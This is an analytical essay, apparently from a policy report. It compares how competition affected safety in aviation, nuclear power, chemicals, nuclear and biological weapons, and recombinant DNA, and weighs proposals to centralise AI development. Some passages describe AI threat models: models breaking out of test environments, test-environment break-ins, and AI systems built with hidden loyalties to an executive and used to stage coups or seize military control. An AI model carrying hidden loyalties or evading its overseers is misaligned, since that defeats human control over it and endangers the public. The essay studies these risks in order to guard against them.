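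A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it probably isn't just that some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety. It was clearest among smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect.

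Rose's study measures profit rather than competition, which limits what it can show about rivalry. Accident rates did not rise after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and Rose cautions that her result is not an argument for or against deregulation. A later study by Madsen, announced by his university, BYU, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target and least likely when they were far above or far below it. Airlines close to their target may have been the most dangerous because a small saving on safety could determine whether they met it.

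### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Nuclear power is a more direct test of how competition affects safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity on competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors that were sold also generated more electricity.

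In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. To use invented figures, if a 1,000-megawatt reactor sold electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner would lose $960,000 in revenue for each day an incident kept it shut.

The improvement may have been small or absent. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in this research, and finds a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. Without the data for 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. The sales probably did no harm, but the evidence that they helped is weak. Emergency shutdowns also cost an owner money immediately. Slow damage, like the corrosion that inspectors missed for years at Davis-Besse, would not show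 up in this measure until late.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a broader study, which found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that broke the rules did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only if they faced competition. Customers can punish misconduct this way only if they learn of it and object to it, whereas the drivers in New York benefited from it.

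### A chemical industry code without penalties

Rivals can also try to raise standards together. During the 1980s a few accidents damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash finds that such codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

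Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others.

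*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using toxicity-weighted emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. Members may have joined partly to protect themselves from criticism. But they may also have reported their emissions more honestly, and their slower progress was not statistically significant in the tests that best controlled for lasting differences between firms.

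Later research found that the code had opposite effects on accidents and pollution:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% fall, by one method; 0.66 fewer by another |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more toxic pollution than at comparable plants |
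| *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* | 1,460 plants, 1995–2010 | No significant change in accidents after independent certification became compulsory in 2005 |

A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. But the gap between the two accident estimates shows how much the results depend on the statistical method, so the method may account for part of the contrast.

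### When does competition help?

Four conditions help to explain why the results differ.

| Industry | Can buyers see safety? | Does a failure hurt the firm responsible? | Does a regulator set a minimum? | Does one failure hurt the whole industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testing | They see the result and want leniency | Little, unless the state catches it | Yes, but cheating is hard to detect | Little |
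| Airlines | They see crashes but not maintenance | Yes | Yes, with powers to ground aircraft | Partly |
| Nuclear power | Rarely | Yes, a closed reactor earns nothing | Yes, with powers to close plants | Very much |
| Chemicals | Rarely | Explosions do, pollution much less | Yes, for some hazards | Yes |
| AI in late 2026 | They see usefulness but few of the dangers | Partly | Weak in most places | Mixed |

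Of the four conditions, who bears the damage from a failure fits the results best. Competition or self-regulation did the least harm, and sometimes helped, where a failure cost the firm itself money. A legal minimum is not enough if firms can evade it. New York inspected every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, yet garages remained lenient. Firms that are blamed for one another's failures have a reason to watch one another, but this worked better for nuclear operators, whose institute was backed by a regulator, than for chemical companies. This ranking is tentative because four industries are too few to separate the effects of four conditions.

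Customers soon notice when an AI assistant writes faulty code, and competition should help correct that. But they can't see whether a model would break out of a test environment or help an attacker. Savage finds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality in aviation. Some AI buyers also want fewer safeguards, much as drivers want a lenient garage. A draft Pentagon request to OpenAI, for example, asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

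AI accidents do hurt developers. OpenAI, for example, lost training time after the Hugging Face attack. But some victims of the 2026 test failures noticed nothing until the developer told them. A developer can expect to avoid some of the consequences of an accident if outsiders are unlikely to find out about it.

The legal minimum for AI is also low, since no American agency has a general power to stop a frontier model the way the nuclear regulator can stop a reactor. The voluntary White House accord resembles Responsible Care. Its external audits may not strengthen it much, because compulsory certification had no clear effect on chemical accidents. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. Having a public body assign the auditors could remove much of that temptation.

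On this evidence, competition is likely to reduce the AI faults that customers notice and dislike, but it is more likely to increase dangers to people who aren't customers, especially when buyers prefer more permissive models.

### Why nobody has done this for AI developers

A comparable study of AI would have too few firms and too few accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five frontier developers had ten serious incidents a year in total, and that half the data came from periods of strong competition. Researchers would need about seven years of data for an 80% chance of detecting that competition had doubled the rate. Detecting a difference as small as the 7.4% in Rose's study would take about 500 years.

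Researchers also lack an agreed measure of AI safety. Airlines count an accident when someone dies or is seriously hurt, or when an aircraft suffers substantial damage. AI companies have no such rule, so Irregular and Anthropic could count the same test failures differently.

Most of the data come from the developers themselves, which could make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching its own records, so a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Rose's study shows how misleading such records can be. Serious accidents, which are hard to hide, were about 35% more likely on international flights. Yet airlines reported only 1% to 5% as many lesser incidents on those flights as on comparable domestic ones, probably in part because the reports were hard to check.

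Better data could make a study possible within a few years. It would need:

- a common definition of a serious incident, including near misses, and a legal duty to report every one
- the number of test runs or hours of use, so that researchers could calculate rates as they do for flights
- the days of safety testing before each release, and the planned as well as the actual release date
- results from the same unpublished safety tests, run by an independent body on every major model

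Researchers could then compare models instead of companies, which would give them dozens of cases a year. They would still need an event that changed competition for some developers and not others, as the reactor sales did, and a rival's surprise launch might be one. If developers about to release a model cut their planned testing after such a launch, while those with no release due did not, that would be fairly strong evidence that competition caused the cuts.

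King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because American law had required plants to report toxic emissions since 1987. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### Accidents small enough to learn from

These industries had frequent accidents with limited damage. The airlines in Rose's study averaged more than 30 accidents a year, and *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) puts the cost of American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Customers, insurers and regulators could respond to each accident before the next one. Competition improves safety largely through these responses, so it offers much less protection against a catastrophic first accident.

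The studies also measure average rates, which mostly reflect ordinary accidents. An industry can have fewer small accidents while the risk of a very large one grows. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but the chemical industry survived and had five years to write a code. A severe loss of control over AI might not leave that much time to respond.

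## History: nuclear weapons, biological weapons and recombinant DNA

American chemical companies wrote their code after the Bhopal disaster, but people working on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) had to decide how careful to be before any large accident had happened. In each case several organisations pursued the technology separately. The cases differ in how much those organisations could see of one another's work, and in whether the work needed a scarce material that someone could control.

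| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | One very large wartime project, two main rivals after 1949, nine armed states today | A few states, including both superpowers | Many university laboratories, then companies |
| Could they see one another? | Hardly at all before the satellites of the 1960s | No | Mostly, because scientists published and visited |
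| Was there a material to control? | Enriched uranium and plutonium | No, microbes multiply from a tiny sample | No, but most laboratories needed public grants |
| What happened to safety? | Fires, fallout and lost bombs, but no accidental nuclear explosion | An anthrax leak that the Soviet government hid for 13 years | No known outbreak |

### A race with a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project, began largely from fear of a German bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. He had no intelligence from Germany; he assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and had drawn the same conclusion.

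The Germans knew much the same physics, but at about the time of Compton's warning their authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort to affect the war, and kept the work at the scale of a research programme.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 American investigators following the Allied armies found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves still wasn't satisfied until Germany collapsed the next spring, though he had joined the race on much less evidence.

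The project carried on anyway and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, on these grounds. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said he resigned as soon as he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort. In his own *Rotblat Account*, he also describes his shock in March 1944 when, by his recollection, Groves said over dinner that the bomb's main purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that as the fear of a German bomb faded, many of the project's scientists began to worry about the post-war world instead.

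News that Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb took nearly two and a half years to reach the Manhattan Project. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that a rival willing to stop will do so once it learns that the other side has stopped. The project continued because by then it had a new target in Japan and a new rival in the Soviet Union. Better monitoring can therefore end a race only if the monitored rival is still the reason for racing.

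American officials today know much more about Chinese AI than Groves knew about German physics, since Chinese companies release their models. But like Groves, they can't conclude that there is no secret project just because they haven't found one. People who warn of a rival's progress may also, like Compton, run the projects that would receive more money as a result.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

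In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy from that fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Hans Bethe, who was there, told the story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Teller soon agreed. Compton was harder to reassure. He wrote in his 1956 memoir, in a passage Polborn quotes, that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of human life.

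The danger depends on whether hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. According to Physics Today, nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first test, so the physicists could not completely rule out ignition. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case in a classified report. Where measurements were missing, they made pessimistic assumptions, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch.

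Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To start a reaction that could sustain itself, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The three physicists estimated that this would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material, with all the energy going into the air. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The abstract, which Inside Science reprints in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-sustaining reaction is likely at any temperature. The physicists still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence poor.

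No known calculation supports the figure in popular accounts, which often say that the project went ahead because the odds of ignition were just under three in a million. The number comes from a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton and published in 1959, 14 years after the test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives her figure as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of that. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and contains no probability.

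Polborn calls the figure "pure fantasy" for a more general reason. In any one model of the explosion, the air either burns or doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists had the right model. He suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. As evidence that such models can fail, he cites a hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. The test, Bravo in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of six.

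Bravo is a good reason to distrust a figure as exact as three in a million, but it doesn't support an estimate of 1%. The bomb's designers were making their best guess, whereas the ignition report deliberately exaggerated the danger at each step and still found a margin of safety. The physicists' certainty also seems to have grown with time. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", but in 1991 he said it had been absolutely clear before the test that ignition wouldn't happen.

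Rivalry did less damage here than one might expect. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead with the bomb while the calculations were under way because they were worried about Germany, but they made sure the calculations were done. They didn't ask anyone outside the project how much risk was acceptable. German leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this displeased Hitler. The two sides couldn't check their reasoning against each other's.

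AI developers are in a weaker position than Bethe, who could compare two quantities and show that one was larger. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a much more capable AI would stay under human control, so developers can't give a safety margin, whether 1.6 or any other number.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

After the Second World War, American officials tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's enrichment plant was peaceful, because owning one at all would be a violation.

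Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations in June, adding penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building them.

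Both governments kept working on nuclear weapons during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and American forces tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, which held a veto in the Security Council, abstained.

Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power and was determined to have a bomb. Others put more blame on Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. Oppenheimer thought the opportunity had been brief. When asked in 1965 about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he replied that they should have begun "the day after Trinity", as the first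 test was called.

Control of uranium also proved weaker than the Americans hoped. Groves expected that buying up the best ore would help delay a Soviet bomb by up to 20 years. But the Soviet Union found ore in Central Europe, received designs from spies at Los Alamos, and tested a bomb in 1949. Similar workarounds could defeat controls on AI chips.

Over a longer period, control of nuclear material worked better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and political pressure also helped, but inspectors could at least account for uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and leave detectable traces.

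### Haste, and locks for a rival's warheads

The arms race made some projects more dangerous. In 1957 Britain was running its military reactors at Windscale intensively to make material for a hydrogen bomb, partly because it wanted to finish its tests before an international ban. That October one of the reactors caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. Announcing the date of an AI pause far in advance could similarly give developers a reason to rush.

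Yet rivals also had an interest in the safety of each other's weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. In 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that keep anyone without the code from arming the weapon. That December the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it.

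In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that willingness to help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer is not enough, because the nature of the technology also matters. A government can convey a simple idea in a speech, but more complex safety systems require long contact between engineers, who may have to reveal how a weapon works. In the 1990s American officials refused a Chinese request for technology for locking nuclear weapons.

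Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China was easier the further it was from weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries worked together on nuclear science, and on the safety and security of civil nuclear technology, after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories were more fragile, and ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

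AI companies could share simple ideas in the same way, such as a rule that testers must list every system a model may attack. Methods for making a model follow instructions are harder to give away because they could also make a rival's product more useful, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that developing them could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Stopping was therefore in America's interest whatever the Soviet Union did, but few AI developers think the same is true of stopping work on their best models.

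The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on vaccines and other defences, and it did not set up an inspectorate. Inspection would have been difficult, because the same tanks can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stock but keep a single vial from which to regrow it.

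The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian drug makers. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Some people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed there was a secret American programme until he visited the old American sites in December 1991 and found nothing. According to Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, American double agents had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports. The Soviet officials who might have responded to American restraint couldn't see it. Even if Soviet leaders had known the truth, they might have continued, since they would have gained a weapon that their rival lacked.

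### What happened at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, but could not force an inspection.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they published their findings, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it.

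The most detailed evidence came from a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). The researchers interviewed families to find out where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Of the 77 patients the team identified, 66 had died. The laboratory may have released less than a gram of spores.

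Meselson himself had found the story about meat plausible in the 1980s, when he could speak to Soviet doctors but not visit the city. An able investigator can reach the wrong answer without access to the site and the records, and so can outsiders who depend on an AI developer's own account of an accident.

The Soviet Union was secretive because it had rivals, but a government with no rivals might also have hidden a banned laboratory that had killed its own citizens. The case is therefore stronger evidence about unverified agreements than about the effect of the number of developers. A large data centre is harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, but inspectors of either would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

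### A pause that scientists kept

Recombinant DNA is the best-known case in which competing researchers stopped voluntarily. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes from one organism and insert them into another, usually a common gut bacterium. Some feared this could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

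As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in June 1976.

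The guidelines were binding only on laboratories that received NIH money, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. This was a serious threat to university scientists. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Companies generally followed the guidelines too, even though they had no such grants to lose.

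Companies had several reasons to follow the NIH guidelines. Congress was considering bills that would have imposed stricter rules, and a company caught ignoring the guidelines would have helped those bills pass. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone working in the city. A company that ignored them would also have found it hard to defend itself in court after an accident. Many of the scientists worked in both academia and industry. Herbert Boyer, who signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. From 1980, the NIH also offered to review companies' plans while keeping their trade secrets confidential.

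The race to make human insulin in bacteria tested this compliance. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the resulting bacteria and started again. A Harvard group travelled to a high-security laboratory in England because its work with human genes required one. Genentech's team built the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and won the race in 1978. Competition led to one known violation and a search for the easiest permitted route, but the rules affected how all three groups worked.

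No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research. Good precautions could explain this, but later evidence suggests instead that the hazard was smaller than many had feared, at least for ordinary research. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them under the strictest containment. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and laboratories have since done vast numbers of similar experiments under light precautions. Asilomar is therefore evidence that rivals can hold back together while they find out how dangerous something is, but not that they averted a disaster by doing so.

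The pause was also much less disruptive than an AI pause would be. It lasted about seven months, covered only certain experiments and affected no product on sale. The researchers mostly knew one another, published their results and applied to the same funders. In a 2008 article for *Nature*, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to act early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Companies already produce nearly all frontier AI models.

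The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use the recombinant DNA techniques under discussion. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut has made a related criticism, that the meeting let scientists decide which risks the public should discuss.

### Objections to the comparisons

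Some analysts think these histories are a poor guide to AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals may disagree even about who is ahead. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the international nuclear inspectorate is a doubtful model for AI, partly because its work depends on tracking physical material. Tracking chips can only partly serve the same purpose as tracking uranium.

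In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), the researcher Katja Grace objects to comparing AI development to an arms race. A country that wins an arms race ends up with the weapons, but one that wins an AI race might lose control to the AI. She argues that each side could do best by going slowly whatever the other does, like people crossing thin ice. The closest parallel in nuclear history is the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, since that would have killed the winners too.

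The choice of cases is also a problem. Writers on AI return to the Manhattan Project and Asilomar, which are dramatic and well documented, and pay less attention to projects that governments quietly dropped. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both explored weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, and each lost interest without any treaty. *Death Dust*, by Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, reconstructed that history only in 2020.

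The historical record may overstate how often rivalry ends in failure if historians write less about quiet retreats. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals faced a dangerous technology 100 times, and that 20 cases ended in failure, 10 in an agreement and 70 in a quiet retreat. If historians wrote up 90% of the failures and agreements but only 10% of the retreats, failures would make up 53% of the recorded cases instead of 20%. The record could also understate failures, because some secret programmes and accidents have probably never come to light. Without the pathologists' samples and the fall of the Soviet Union, contaminated meat might still be the official explanation for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

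## Would fewer developers be safer?

The Manhattan Project put almost all American work on the atomic bomb under one command, and some people want governments to develop AI in a similar way. Others would keep several developers but limit their number, or add a cautious public developer. These proposals aim to reduce the pressure to race, but they also change who controls AI and who can notice its faults.

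### Fewer companies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model links more competitors to more haste, find that consolidation can sometimes help. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. A government could limit the number by approving mergers that it would normally block, or by licensing a fixed number of frontier developers. Each developer would have fewer rivals, though they could still race one another.

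*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a voluntary promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and the promise has little effect while several companies are about equally close to AGI.

A cap would also have to deal with newcomers. Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite estimates in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. At those rates, if chip prices stay the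 same, a follower could match today's $1 billion frontier model in two years for about $110 million. A new frontier model would by then cost over $6 billion. A cap that covered only the frontier would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it.

Mergers might even speed up development. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* points out that in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing, mergers often coincide with higher research spending. Faster development benefits customers but gives safety research less time to catch up.

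### One national project

A US congressional commission called for a national AGI project in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a version in which the government directly controls all AGI development. The government could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model by monopolising the necessary computing power. The paper draws on expert interviews to describe seven safety features, and warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

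A national project would end the race between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is much less certain. A tentative analysis by the research organisation Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), explains that pooling computing power could make that race less intense by lengthening the American lead, which would let the United States slow down later.

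By a rough calculation, pooling the computing power of the five main American developers might add about six months to the American lead over China. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 suggest that the five together used about 3.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. The calculation assumes that each doubling is worth 3.25 months, the rate that fits the estimates of China's lag. The real gain would be smaller, because much of that computing power is used to serve customers and Chinese developers would copy some of the progress. If China responded by merging four equally large developers, it would gain 6.5 months by the same calculation, which would cancel the American gain.

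Forethought expects China to speed up in response and to try harder to steal the project's models. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. The Manhattan Project kept going after its original rival had dropped out.

Security is a better argument for centralising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says a national project may be the most secure option, because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks. But it would also attract more determined spies, and a very large project has more people and buildings to protect. The government could instead require the same security from several companies. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, though its researchers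 say they are not security experts.

### One international project

A joint project could remove the race between states as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a single global project could divide its resources between capabilities and safety without fear that a rival would overtake it, and that its member states could restrict it further as needed. The paper also warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one of those states.

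The Baruch Plan failed at the first of these hurdles. Current proposals are at an early stage. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, but its author describes the note as a work in progress and doesn't plan to take it further.

A group of allies could agree more easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a partnership led by the United States. Such a partnership would have more legitimacy than a national project if several democracies were accountable for it. According to the paper, it would probably be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company. However, the partnership would leave out China, so the most dangerous rivalry would remain.

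*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing ownership instead of merging projects. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and investors around the world would own shares in them. A country whose citizens owned part of the winning company would lose less by coming second in the race to AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower enmity without changing the number of teams. The proposal would do less for a government that feared military domination, because foreign shareholders would receive dividends but no control over the host country's army.

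### A cautious public developer

The least disruptive proposal is to add a cautious public developer, which makes private rivals more careful in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. According to the University of Chicago, Switzerland is now pursuing a similar approach.

The public developer would probably have to be near the frontier to have this effect. A company has little reason to change its plans because of a project that has no chance of reaching AGI first. Most governments can't afford to compete with the largest developers, and a public developer that did get close would also face pressure from politicians to win. A smaller one could still test companies' models and publish safety research, but it could do that without taking part in the race.

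### Power in too few hands

The most serious objection to centralising AI is that whoever ran the project could become too powerful. People who seize or hold power by force have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe how very advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed only him. A company executive could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on until systems with it were running in the armed forces. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or take over military robots.

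A single project would make all of this easier. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its models, and it would have no commercial reason to share its best ones. The government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty in its systems would be present throughout both.

Having several suppliers of military AI protects a country from a coup only if they can stop one another. If each has a 5% chance of delivering AI with a hidden loyalty, the risk of a coup is 5% with one supplier. With three independent suppliers, it is 0.7% if a coup needs the systems of at least two, but 14% if one is enough. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions. They therefore recommend buying military AI from several providers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

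Spreading powerful AI widely creates a different danger. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once rivals and open models match Claude Mythos at hacking, much smaller groups could disrupt a country at a critical moment. Davidson and colleagues would therefore vary access by capability, sharing help with strategy widely, giving hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and keeping military research among a few government bodies that watch one another.

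Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing, in which more than 40 companies received exclusive access to Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws, according to ProMarket. This gave more companies the capability, but a private company had set up the group.

Having several developers now doesn't guarantee that they will stay evenly matched. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A company with a four-month lead could then be far ahead of everyone else. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, expect followers to keep catching up indefinitely, largely because each improvement at the frontier takes disproportionately more computing power. Their evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the research, so it may not apply after automation.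 For that case, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that if a few companies dominated AI, they might become part of the security state and could then punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical defence against it.

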